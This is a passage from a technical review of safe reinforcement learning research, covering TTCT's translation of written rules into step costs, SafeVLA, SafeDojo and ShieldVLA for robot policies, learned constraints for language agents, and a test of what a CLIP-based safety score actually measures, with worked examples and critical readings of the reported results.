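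HazardWorld handles a counting rule like this with a budget of three. A budget limits the average across episodes, so an agent that touches lava six times in half of its episodes and never in the rest stays within the budget but breaks the rule in half of its episodes. A budget cannot express a rule about order, such as "do not touch lava after grass", because whether a touch breaks the rule depends on what happened earlier.

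The remedy is to give both the labeler and the policy a memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that when total damage must stay within a limit in every episode, an agent that remembers the damage so far can learn to act optimally. For the lava rule, the agent would remember how many times it has touched lava. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that forgetting part of this record can make a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. An agent that doesn't know whether it has reached the limit must either pass up a valuable reward or risk exceeding the limit.

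Yang and colleagues trained a separate interpreter for each kind of rule, and only the one for sequential rules had a memory. In *From Text to Trajectory*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Dong, Zhu and colleagues instead trained one model, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), for all their rules.

### Matching trajectories with the rules they break

TTCT has one encoder for behavior and one for text. In the behavior encoder, small networks turn each observation and action into a list of numbers. A causal transformer then processes the sequence of lists, computing an output for each item from only that item and earlier ones. The output at step $t$, written $H_t$, therefore summarizes the episode up to that step, so the model can assess an episode still in progress.

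For the rule, the pretrained language model BERT produces an embedding $L$. The program then computes a scaled cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}_t=e^{\alpha}\cos(H_t,L)$$

The model learns the scale $\alpha$ during training. A high score indicates that the behavior breaks the rule.

Dong and colleagues trained both encoders on pairs of a trajectory and a rule it breaks, with each trajectory ending at the first violation. Each update scores every trajectory in a batch of 194 pairs against every rule in the batch. A softmax turns each trajectory's scores into shares that add up to 1, and training moves these shares toward targets that favor the rules the trajectory breaks.

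One trajectory can break several rules. Stepping on water and then on lava violates both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". Suppose a batch contains these two rules and one about grass, with scores of 2, 1 and 1. The softmax converts these scores to shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. Under the paper's formula, the targets are 42%, 42% and 16%, so training raises the score of the rule about water and lava and lowers the other two. The loss also includes the reverse comparison, from each rule to the trajectories that break it.

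This training links a rule's wording directly to behavior. TTCT takes the agent's observations and actions as input, so it doesn't need Lou and colleagues' hand-written descriptor or POLCO's labels for every cell.

### Finding the step that breaks the rule

The contrastive loss uses only the last embedding of each trajectory, so it provides no direct information about when the violation happened. Dong and colleagues added a within-trajectory loss that compares the steps of one trajectory with each other. If $p_t$ is the share of step $t$ after a softmax over the scores of all $T$ steps, the loss for one pair is:

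$$\mathcal L_{\text{WT}}=-\frac1T\Bigl(\log p_T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t)\Bigr)$$

The loss is small when the last step, where the violation occurs, has almost the entire share.

Suppose an agent following the rule "do not touch lava after grass" crosses floor, lava, grass, floor and lava. Touching lava is allowed at step 2 but breaks the rule at step 5. A model that ignores order might score the five steps 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2. Each lava step then gets a 35% share, and the loss is 0.36. If the model learns to score the steps 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, the last step's share rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.05. The lava looks the same both times, so the transformer has to use the earlier steps to tell the two touches apart.

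### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

Even a perfect detector would give this agent a cost of 0 for four steps and then a cost of 1. The cost would not flag step 3, when the agent stepped on the grass that made lava forbidden. Researchers call such a cost signal sparse. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a late result is called temporal credit assignment.

In *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem for rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode. They trained a network to assign rewards to each step so that their sum matched the reward the agent received.

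TTCT adapts this idea to costs. One layer predicts a total cost $\hat C(y)$ from the rule $y$ alone. Another predicts a cost $\hat c_t$ for each step before the violation, using the rule's embedding and the summary $H_t$ weighted by its similarity to the rule. Training makes the two predictions agree:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CA}}=\mathbb E\left[\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t-\hat C(y)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

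When the agent trains, its cost is 1 if the similarity score reaches a threshold $\beta$, and $\hat c_t$ otherwise. For the path above, the costs might look like this, with invented numbers in the last column:

| Step | Cell | Cost from a perfect detector | Cost with assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Lava | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Grass | 0 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Floor | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Lava | 1 | 1 |

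The first four costs add up to 0.50. If $\hat C(y)$ is 0.50, the loss is zero, but it would also be zero if each of the four steps had a cost of 0.125. The loss therefore does not determine which steps are risky. Liu and colleagues used an observed total, but here the total is another prediction, so both predictions could shrink toward zero together without increasing the loss. Any useful pattern has to come from the embeddings and similarity weights, which this loss leaves unchanged.

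In the paper's three case studies, TTCT mostly assigned costs sensibly. Under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the agent crossed grass first, which was allowed, and TTCT gave relatively high costs to its later steps on lava. TTCT then gave small but rising costs as the agent crossed the floor toward more grass. Under a limit of eight touches of lava, the highest cost before the violation came at the eighth touch.

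The remaining case is harder to interpret. The agent started with 20 hit points (HP) and lost 3 on lava and 2 on grass. TTCT assigned higher costs to lava, and the researchers concluded that it had recognized lava as more dangerous. But the lava steps they compared came later in the episode, and TTCT's costs also rose as the agent approached a violation, so the timing could explain the higher costs.

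*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) ties step costs more closely to evidence, though it uses no language. It estimates the probability that an episode has not yet broken an unknown rule, learning from whole trajectories or their opening parts that have been labelled as accepted or rejected. A step's cost is the amount by which it lowers the logarithm of this probability. If stepping on grass lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the cost is $\log(0.9/0.6)\approx0.41$. Low and colleagues describe these costs as surrogates that are useful for control, and do not claim to recover the true ones.

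### Giving the policy a memory

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) found that a policy without a summary of the past could not fully comply with a rule that depended on the past. For such rules, better costs alone would not be enough.

Dong and colleagues therefore use two copies of TTCT's encoders. One copy computes the costs and is frozen so that policy training cannot change what counts as a violation. The other gives the policy a summary of the episode and the rule, and is fine-tuned along with the policy using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

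### Rules and episodes

The researchers tested TTCT on a 12 × 12 version of HazardWorld's grid and on the SafetyGoal robot task. They designed more than 200 rules in four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantitative | "Please touch water less than three times." |
| Sequential | "After walking past lava, don't go back to the water." |
| Relational | "Maintain a safe distance of 0.25 from the hazard." |
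| Mathematical | The agent has 20 HP and loses 3 on grass and 2 on lava |

HazardWorld already had budgetary and sequential rules, so only the mathematical category in Dong and colleagues' work is really new. It requires the model to add up different amounts of damage and, in some rules, to subtract HP that the agent regains from water. Dong and colleagues describe earlier work as mainly concerned with single states or objects, which is fair for Lou and colleagues, whose rules each name one hazard, but less fair for HazardWorld.

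An episode ends as soon as the agent breaks its rule, so the average true cost per episode is the share of episodes with a violation. The agent also loses any reward it could have collected later, so even an agent trained only for reward has some reason to obey.

The researchers wrote a function to check each rule. These functions supply the true costs, but in the condition that uses TTCT, the costs come from TTCT's predictions. The task description suggests that the functions still ended the episode in that condition when a rule was broken. If so, the agent could also learn about real violations from the reward it lost.

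### Fewer violations than with true costs

Dong and colleagues trained agents with three constrained algorithms, using the true costs in some runs and TTCT's costs in others. PPO-Lagrangian uses the standard multiplier, and CPPO-PID uses the PID updates described earlier. FOCOPS first finds the best constrained update, whether or not the policy network can represent it, then projects it back onto the network. Each table entry gives the average reward, followed by the share of episodes with a violation.

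| Task and algorithm | True costs | TTCT | TTCT without cost assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71 / 61% | 2.70 / 28% | 2.57 / 56% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.00 / 40% | 2.01 / 28% | 2.00 / 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53 / 58% | 1.52 / 48% | 0.79 / 43% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 26% | 0.23 / 19% | −0.62 / 35% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 / 35% | 0.36 / 11% | −0.08 / 29% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | −0.63 / 41% | 0.02 / 10% | −0.63 / 23% |

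Plain PPO, which ignores cost, earned 2.55 points with violations in 88% of episodes on the grid, and 0.23 points with violations in 32% of episodes in the robot task.

TTCT's costs led to fewer violations than true costs in all six comparisons, with similar or higher reward. The paper's claim of violation rates "up to 4.0x" lower matches the FOCOPS result in the robot task, where the rate fell from 41% to 10%. The agent with true costs was a weak baseline there because it broke the rules more often than plain PPO. On the grid, the violation rate fell by a factor of about 2.2 at most, and the ten-point improvement for FOCOPS there was smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

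The agents were still far from safe. The best agents on the grid broke their rule in more than a quarter of episodes, and the researchers acknowledge that TTCT may not eliminate violations. In a separate test with CPPO-PID, TTCT had the lowest violation rate for each of three types of rule.

### Denser, not more correct

Predicted costs can train a safer agent than true costs because they can arrive before a violation. True costs identify every violation correctly, but only when it is too late to avoid it. An algorithm can still learn from them with a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from a given state. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) notes that such a critic can pass the cost of a collision back to the states before it. But when each episode has at most one cost, it can take many episodes to separate the effect of stepping on grass from that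 of every other action. If TTCT assigns a cost to that step, the agent gets a signal as soon as it steps on the grass.

The ablation in the table's last column supports this explanation. Without cost assignment, TTCT only detects violations, and its agents broke the rules less often than agents with true costs in four comparisons and more often in two. Adding cost assignment reduced violations in five of the six. The exception was FOCOPS on the grid, where violations rose slightly while reward nearly doubled. So most of the improvement seems to come from the extra costs at earlier steps, and little from the detector.

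Extra costs also make the constraint stricter. TTCT's step costs are always above zero, so its agents accumulate more cost than they would from violations alone, and the Lagrange multiplier rises further at the same budget. A cost of 0.01 at each of 200 steps adds up to 2, twice the cost of a violation. Quint and colleagues' 2019 automaton-based warnings largely avoided this because they subtracted cost when the agent moved away from danger.

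A useful control would have given the agents true costs with a smaller budget. Dong and colleagues did compare 200 policies from each condition, and those trained with TTCT offered better combinations of reward and safety, which is evidence that strictness isn't the whole explanation. However, an agent that breaks its rule in 28% of episodes instead of 61% usually has more time to collect objects, so a similar total reward suggests that it collects them more slowly.

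Low and colleagues' experiments suggest that when the true costs are already dense, learned costs mainly make agents more cautious. In their tasks, the simulator can assign a cost at every step, and the limit is 25 per episode. Agents trained on learned costs stayed within the limit on all eight tasks in the main table, while PPO-Lagrangian with true costs exceeded it on three. But the agents with learned costs earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven.

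### How well TTCT detects violations

An appendix to *From Text to Trajectory* reports how accurately TTCT judges whether a trajectory breaks a rule.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% |
| Recall | 98.2% |
| Precision | 80.8% |
| F1 score | 88.7% |

For every 100 real violations, TTCT therefore misses about 2 and raises about 23 false alarms. The four figures imply that only about 8% of the tested pairs contained a violation, so a model that never predicted one would be about 92% accurate. TTCT raised about twice as many false alarms per violation as Lou and colleagues' fine-tuned labeler, but the rules it was tested on were more complex.

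The researchers set the threshold $\beta$ to the value that best separated violations from safe behavior. They do not mention choosing it on separate data, so the results may be slightly optimistic. During policy training, TTCT also reassesses the episode after every step, so a safe episode of 200 steps gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. The appendix does not report how often this happens.

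Another concern is that the training trajectories came from a random policy. An agent that has learned to collect objects efficiently moves quite differently from a random one, but TTCT's cost encoders stay frozen. Low and colleagues instead label new trajectories and retrain their estimator as the policy changes.

Long episodes are also difficult. In a test on the grid, detection improved as trajectories grew longer, then declined slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the transformer's difficulty capturing the whole sequence. They trained TTCT on trajectories of 200 steps. A robot that made ten decisions per second would reach that length in 20 seconds, so applying a rule to an afternoon of cleaning would require some way to condense the history.

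### Rules written from templates

Unlike HazardWorld's rules, which crowd workers wrote, TTCT's came from a program. A descriptor analyzed trajectories collected with a random policy and filled in predefined templates. This makes it easy to produce matching pairs of text and behavior, but it also means that TTCT learned from examples produced by hand-written code. TTCT therefore removes the need for hand-written cost functions only when the agent trains.

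The templates make these experiments a weak test of new wordings. Dong and colleagues assigned 80% of the trajectory-rule pairs to training and 20% to testing, so the same sentence could appear in both sets with different trajectories. HazardWorld, by contrast, reserved a fifth of its sentences for evaluation. BERT may well help TTCT handle paraphrases, but the paper's suggestion that TTCT opens the way to "total free-form" constraints goes beyond the experiments.

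### Transfer to LavaWall

Dong and colleagues also used TTCT in LavaWall without training it further. In their version of this grid, a wall of lava with one opening separates the agent from the reward. They call this transfer "zero-shot", but the term applies only to the labeler, because they still trained a policy in LavaWall. They report that this policy had a low violation rate, comparable to that of a policy trained on true costs. TTCT's costs beat the true ones in the main experiments, but they do not claim the same for LavaWall.

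The LavaWall test mainly covers new layouts. The paper describes LavaWall's hazards as different from those in the training grid, but lava was one of that grid's three hazards, and LavaWall only arranges it differently. The change of environment is also small, since the task stays the same and the observations must be similar enough for TTCT to process them without retraining. Yang and colleagues had already used a version of LavaWall for a similar test of POLCO in 2020.

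TTCT could have been tested on a new hazard by training it with only water and grass and then introducing lava. The word "lava" appeared in BERT's pretraining data, so BERT might still produce a reasonable embedding of the rule. But the trajectory encoder learned what each terrain looks like only from the grid, so it would have no basis for connecting an unfamiliar code in the agent's observations with the word "lava".

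## 2025 and 2026: where costs come from in training robot policies and language agents

TTCT's agents observed codes for grid cells or lists of sensor readings, but a household robot has to work from camera images. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies map these images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot behavior.

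Vision-language-action (VLA) policies already accept language, but they can learn to follow thousands of instructions without encountering a prohibition. TTCT gave the text of a rule to both the cost labeler and the policy, whereas SafeVLA and SafeDojo, two prominent systems for training safer VLA policies, don't give it to either.

### SafeVLA: five hazards chosen by the designers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned a policy for a simulated mobile robot with an arm and two cameras. The robot had to find an object in a house, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both. The researchers state the problem as a CMDP with several costs:

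$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},l)\Bigr]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

The instruction $l$ affects the reward but not the costs $c_i$ or the limits $b_i$. In Yang and colleagues' version, the text of the rule determined both the cost and the budget.

The costs come from five hazards:

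- corners, where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
- blind spots, where it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but no longer sees
- fragile collections, where it damages items near its target
- critical points, where it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stovetop, which it must not touch

A program checks the simulator's state and assigns a cost of 1 for each violation. Blind spots, fragile collections and critical points depend on a sequence of events, and the program assigns their cost only at the last step. TTCT tried to assign cost to earlier steps, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work.

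In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Zhang and colleagues instead describe two costs. One counts the steps in which the robot hits something that could damage it, and the other adds 1 when the robot displaces one object and 2 when it displaces several. The sums of the two costs exactly match the totals in the later version, so the five hazards appear to be a new description of the same measurements.

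The main comparison is with FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same kind of policy for reward alone. Each entry gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode.

| Method | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

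The fixed penalty lowered both cost and success in two tasks and failed to lower cost in the third. SafeVLA's adjustable multipliers lowered cost in all three without reducing success. In the conference abstract, Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost and 3.85% more success than the best earlier method. The 83.58% matches the reduction in total cost across the three tasks, and about two thirds of that reduction comes from the combined task. The 3.85% is a relative increase, from an average success rate of about 78% to 81%.

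In the finding task, the researchers set the cost limit to 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, and the policy's average cost ended up below the limit each time. When they changed the colors, lighting and materials of the houses together, the average cost rose from 1.9 to 3.2, still far below FLaRe's cost in unaltered houses.

These experiments ran entirely in simulation, and none varied the safety rules. In the March 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply throughout a task and are not linked to particular instructions. They suggest that handling safety requirements given in language may require reformulating the problem.

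### SafeDojo: predicted contact in generated video

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA policy for a robot arm inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made a planned series of movements. The policy can explore freely because collisions in generated video cause no damage.

For each instruction and starting image, the policy produces 16 candidate trajectories. One network scores the generated frames for task success. A second network, the safety head, uses the world model's internal state and the planned movements to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest per-step probabilities, and a Lagrange multiplier rises when the average cost of the candidates exceeds 0.2.

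Suppose the safety head assigns a probability of 0.9 to four steps and 0.1 to the next twelve highest. The cost is $(4\times0.9+12\times0.1)/16=0.3$, which is over the limit. But if only two steps score 0.9 and the next fourteen score 0.05, the cost is about 0.16. A brief collision can therefore stay within the training budget, although any contact counts as a failure in the evaluation.

The safety head learned from the simulator's collision labels, which are ground-truth costs like those that trained POLCO's interpreter. For each of four groups of tasks, the researchers used 1,500 trajectories, half of which contained a collision. Unlike the interpreter, the safety head receives no text, and someone decided in advance that touching an obstacle is the violation.

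On held-out data, the safety head scored a random contact step higher than a random contact-free step 91–97% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then compared the resulting policy with one trained by SafeVLA's method from the same starting point. The collision-free rates below are averages of the paper's per-task results.

| Measure | SafeVLA's method | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacle positions: task completed | 54.3% | 64.5% |
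| Familiar obstacle positions: no collision | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Familiar obstacle positions: completed without collision | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| New obstacle positions: task completed | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| New obstacle positions: no collision | 75.9% | 73.8% |
| New obstacle positions: completed without collision | 49.5% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo's headline gain of 8.25 percentage points in safe completion came mostly from completing more tasks, and its collisions were only slightly less frequent than with SafeVLA's method. The predicted costs still seem to have helped, since WMPO, a world-model method with no safety cost, avoided collisions in only about 64% of episodes. With the obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo's advantage in safe completion almost disappeared. If each of the 16 tasks had 50 trials, as the per-task percentages suggest, the remaining difference is a single trial out of 800.

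The real-robot results were better. In 50 trials, SafeDojo's policy completed the task without touching the obstacle 70% of the time, against 36% for SafeVLA's method. *SafeDojo* urges caution because each task had only ten trials. It also notes that yes-or-no collision labels don't show how hard the robot hit something or how narrowly it missed.

### ShieldVLA: written questions about each frame

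A generative vision-language model can label robot behavior from a written description of danger, much as Lou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge violations in a grid world. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, used Qwen3-VL-8B, a frozen model with about 8 billion parameters, to score camera frames against a rubric. For robot navigation, the basic rubric has five questions, each with a weight:

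| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving toward an obstacle? | 4 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle now? | 5 |
| How much of the obstacle is hidden from view? | 2 |
| How much room is there to maneuver? | 3 |

The model gives each question a danger score from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies each score by the question's weight and adds the results. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of $3+2+0+1+1.2=7.2$ out of 19.

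This total, $\rho$, has no natural threshold between safe and unsafe. Tayal and Nambi therefore fit a logistic regression to episodes, each labeled only by whether anything unsafe happened. The fit gives a safety margin $\ell=-(a\rho+b)$, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. With $a=0.5$ and $b=-4$, a total of 7.2 gives a margin of 0.4, and a total of 12.2, after the robot touches the obstacle, gives −2.1.

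The method thus needs a safety label for each episode, but not for each frame. These labels are crude, because if a robot drives safely for 95 steps and then hits a wall, the regression treats all frames in that episode as unsafe.

Next, a network called a safety critic learns whether the robot can still avoid danger:

$$Q(o,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\min\Bigl(\ell(o),\ \max_{a'}Q(o',a')\Bigr)$$

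Here $o$ is the current observation, $a$ is an action, and $o'$ is the next observation. If the current margin is 0.4 but the best next action has a value of −0.5, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the value is $0.04-0.45=-0.41$, so the critic marks the situation as unsafe before any contact occurs. When the critic's value is above a threshold, training improves only the task reward. Otherwise, training pushes the policy toward safer actions, regardless of reward.

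### How accurate were the labels?

Tayal and Nambi compared the scores with true distances in a simulated navigation task. Using 160 sampled robot positions, they measured how often the labeler ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one in the difficult cases before contact. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested two sizes of the model, with the original rubric and with two more questions added.

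| Model | Five questions | Seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 51.2% | 60.8% |

With the original rubric, the smaller model gave the same score to every question about a frame, so splitting danger into five questions achieved nothing. The larger model, with seven questions, did only slightly better than chance.

Yet labels from the two models produced similar policies. In the navigation task, the policy trained on the larger model's labels reached its goal without a violation in 54% of episodes and spent 6.9 steps per episode too close to the obstacle. The figures were 56% and 7.6 steps with the smaller model's labels, and 34% and 14.6 steps with SafeVLA's method.

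The accuracy of the labels just before contact therefore explains little of ShieldVLA's advantage. The scores may be much better at distinguishing an obstacle across the room from one directly ahead, which could be enough to train a useful critic. How the policy uses the critic also matters, because when Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as a Lagrangian penalty, safe success fell to 33% and the policy spent 7.8 steps too close. They do not report a run with shuffled labels, which would help show how much the policy depends on the model's labels.

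They did train a policy with true distances in a simpler task, in which a car seen from above steers around circular obstacles. That policy reached its goal safely in 38% of episodes with a cost of 1.13, compared with 32% and 1.30 for the policy trained on the model's scores. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, or smaller. The result is encouraging, but the obstacles are much easier to see from above than from a robot's own camera.

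In another comparison, a simple collision signal replaced the scores. This reduced the cost in the navigation task from 6.9 to 2.8, but also safe success from 54% to 31%. Both also fell for a robot arm reaching around a cylinder. On two household tasks from SafeVLA's benchmark, however, the collision signal led to more violations. Detailed predicted costs made TTCT's agents safer in most comparisons, but here their effect on safety depended on the task.

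Across all five environments, all simulated, ShieldVLA raised safe success by an average of 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA's method. The abstract also claims a 57% average reduction in cost, but the reductions in the results table average about 47%.

ShieldVLA brings written safety criteria into training only through the labeler's prompt. The policy never receives this rubric, which stays fixed within each environment once the researchers have refined it. A larger model proposed the two extra questions, about overlapping an obstacle and being near its edge, after Tayal and Nambi showed it pairs of frames that the scores had ranked in the wrong order.

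### From robots to language agents

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose using the same formalism for systems in which a language model makes the decisions. The state is the text so far, such as a conversation, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A mapping $M$ translates each written rule into a cost function:

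$$M:\mathcal X\rightarrow C$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the set of possible rules. Given "Do not reveal private data", $M$ should return a function that assigns a cost whenever the agent's next words would disclose such data. Grounding here involves no camera, but it is still necessary because the same phone number may be private in one conversation and public in another.

Much of the proposal addresses a different problem, how to discover constraints that nobody has written down. Chua and colleagues infer both the reward and the costs from examples of good and bad behavior. In a text game, a bad example might be a player who drinks poison and dies. The policy then maximizes the learned reward minus the learned costs, each with its own adjustable multiplier. Chua and colleagues also focus particularly on the worst outcomes, because an average can hide rare but serious failures.

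It can be unclear which rule a bad example breaks. In one dialogue from Chua and colleagues, the model names Berlin as the capital of France and then insults the user. A learner has to work out whether the answer is bad because of the mistake, the insult or both. Chua and colleagues suggest separate cost functions for toxicity and factual accuracy, but someone has to choose these categories, much as Zhang and colleagues chose their five hazards.

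Their evidence is a proof of concept in a text-based navigation environment. They report fewer violations when the danger zones change, and no violations when they apply the learned constraints to a distilled BERT model. BERT models are designed mainly to process text, not to write it, so this is weak support for applying the method to a chatbot or an agent that uses software tools. The evidence also does little to test $M$, because the costs came from examples of behavior, not unfamiliar written rules.

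### A new rule or a fixed list

| System | What defines a violation | Source of the costs used in training | Where a written safety rule enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLCO | A sentence given for each episode | An interpreter trained on correct masks | The interpreter's input |
| SafeVLA | Five hazards chosen by the designers | The simulator | Nowhere |
| SafeDojo | Contact with an obstacle | A network trained on collision labels | Nowhere |
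| ShieldVLA | A rubric fixed for each environment | A vision-language model calibrated on episode labels | The labeler's prompt |
| Chua and colleagues' proposal | Good and bad examples | Learned cost functions | The mapping $M$, in principle |

With a fixed list of cost functions, the system can't misread a rule because it doesn't have to interpret language, and engineers can test each function before training. Many hazards also don't depend on the owner's wishes. For example, a robot should avoid knocking a knife off a table in any home. Describing such a hazard in a sentence in each episode would add a source of error without adding useful information.

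The list becomes a problem when the rules differ between homes or tasks. If an owner adds "and stay off the rug" to an instruction, SafeVLA's policy receives the words, but its training never connected them with a cost. The owner also cannot permit an exception. A robot trained never to touch a hot stovetop may be unable to help when someone asks it to move a burning pan.

HazardWorld's rules changed between episodes, so an agent could not do well by learning a single set of hazards. The newer robot experiments have no comparable test. They test policies on new layouts, changes in appearance and, for SafeDojo, a real robot, but not on whether they can follow a reworded rule, a combination of separately learned rules or a new kind of rule.

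Developers could fairly easily write a new rule into ShieldVLA's labeler. Scoring 25,600 frames with the larger model took about 26 minutes on eight graphics processors. They would still have to mark which episodes broke the new rule, recalibrate the scores and retrain the policy. An owner could change the rules between cleaning sessions only if the policy took the rules as input and learned from episodes with varying rules.

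## October 2026: a test of what an image-based safety score measures

ShieldVLA's two labelers produced similar policies, although one of them ranked difficult frames no better than chance. A safer policy is therefore weak evidence that the labels used to train it are accurate. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested an image-based safety score separately from any policy trained on it. The score did change before collisions, but they concluded that this was mostly because the view from the car stopped resembling the racetrack scene that the score's captions all describe.

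### From eight captions to a confidence score

The score comes from the same researchers' own method, which they presented in September in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. A frozen CLIP model compares each frame with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. One of the safe captions is "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and one of the danger captions is "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The program averages the cosine similarities in each group to get $s_+$ for safety and $s_-$ for danger, then computes a margin $m$ and a confidence $\kappa$:

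$$m=s_+-s_-,\qquad \kappa=\bigl|\,2\sigma(100\,m)-1\,\bigr|$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $s_+$ is 0.28 and $s_-$ is 0.25, the margin is 0.03 and the confidence is 0.91. If they drop to 0.26 and 0.24, the margin is 0.02 and the confidence is 0.76. The confidence falls even though the frame matches the danger captions less well.

Because of the absolute value, $\kappa$ would also be high if a frame matched the danger captions much better than the safe ones. This rarely matters for frames from the driver's viewpoint, 99% of which had a positive margin. In training, $\kappa$ scales a bonus added to the agent's reward.

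### Scoring policies that never receive the score

A policy trained on a score adapts its behavior to that score, which makes it hard to tell whether the score detects danger or the policy has learned to obtain high scores. Tetteh and Fleming avoided this problem by scoring frames from policies trained without a vision-language model. These policies drove a car in FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack with walls and barriers, and could not respond to the scores.

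The main analysis covers 130 isolated contacts in 180 episodes by three policies. A contact is isolated if the car had gone at least 20 steps without one before it. The researchers compared the scores 5, 10 and 15 steps before each contact with scores from contact-free moments in the same episode. They express most differences in standard deviations, so −1 means a score was one standard deviation lower than at the comparison moments.

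Confidence was lower than usual from about 20 steps (0.8 seconds in this simulator) before contact, and stayed roughly level as the collision approached.

Such a drop could occur just because a car about to crash is usually close to something. The researchers therefore matched each pre-contact frame with contact-free frames that had similar hazard geometry, such as the distance and direction of the nearest hazard. They also tried matching on the distance to hazards ahead and the time until the car would reach one. Before matching, confidence was 0.160 lower in the pre-contact frames than at the comparison moments. Under five versions of the matching, it was still between 0.131 and 0.153 lower, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

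The score therefore contains some information about upcoming contact beyond these measures of distance and direction. This is compatible with the September paper, which found that no CLIP score *rose* before contact.

### Two explanations for the drop

Tetteh and Fleming compare two explanations for changes in the score. Under the hazard-detection account, the score changes because an obstacle is coming into view. Under the scene-template account, it changes because the frame no longer resembles a car on a racetrack, the scene that all eight captions describe. For example, a car that has skidded sideways might face a blank wall, which looks unlike that scene whether or not the car is about to hit anything.

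| What the researchers vary | Prediction if the score detects hazards | Prediction if it measures resemblance to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest hazard | The drop is largest when a hazard is near | The drop can be large when hazards are far away |
| Subject of the caption | Captions that name a collision respond most | Captions that describe the track respond most |
| Meaning of the caption | Reversing the meaning changes the response | Reversing the meaning changes little if the scene stays the same |

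### Larger drops when hazards are far away

In pre-contact frames, confidence was 0.34 standard deviations below normal when the nearest hazard was close, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. It was 1.37 below when the nearest hazard was far away. Confidence also dropped more when no hazard lay within 45 degrees of straight ahead (−1.80) than when one did (−0.79), but the −1.80 figure comes from only eight episodes.

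This is the opposite of what a hazard detector should produce. However, the researchers did not formally test differences between the groups, and the intervals for near and far hazards overlap slightly.

Some of the cars in the far group may have hit the track's walls. The hazards for this group were more than 0.93 distance units away, yet contact followed within 15 steps. In the September paper, even the fastest type of policy averaged only 5.7 units per 1,000-step episode. At that pace, a car would travel about 0.09 units in 15 steps, assuming that both papers use the same unit. Walls also carry a cost in FormulaOne, but they may not be among the hazards whose distance the researchers logged. In that case, a score that responded to an approaching wall would appear to respond to nothing. Repeating the analysis with the distance to the object each car hit would settle this.

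### What the captions contribute

For the caption tests, which don't depend on hazard distances, the researchers kept the stored frames and changed only the text. Before contact, similarity fell by 0.53 standard deviations for the caption about being off the track and by 0.43 for the caption about being centered on it. For the two captions that name a collision without mentioning the track, it fell by 0.26 and 0.08, neither clearly different from zero. If the score detected hazards, similarity to those two captions should have risen.

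Tetteh and Fleming then rewrote the safe captions and measured the average similarity to each new set.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | The racecar is centered on the track | −0.53 |
| Negated | The racecar is not centered on the track | −0.51 |
| Absurd | The racecar is made of cheese | −0.36 |
| Unrelated | A bowl of fruit on a wooden table | +0.44 |

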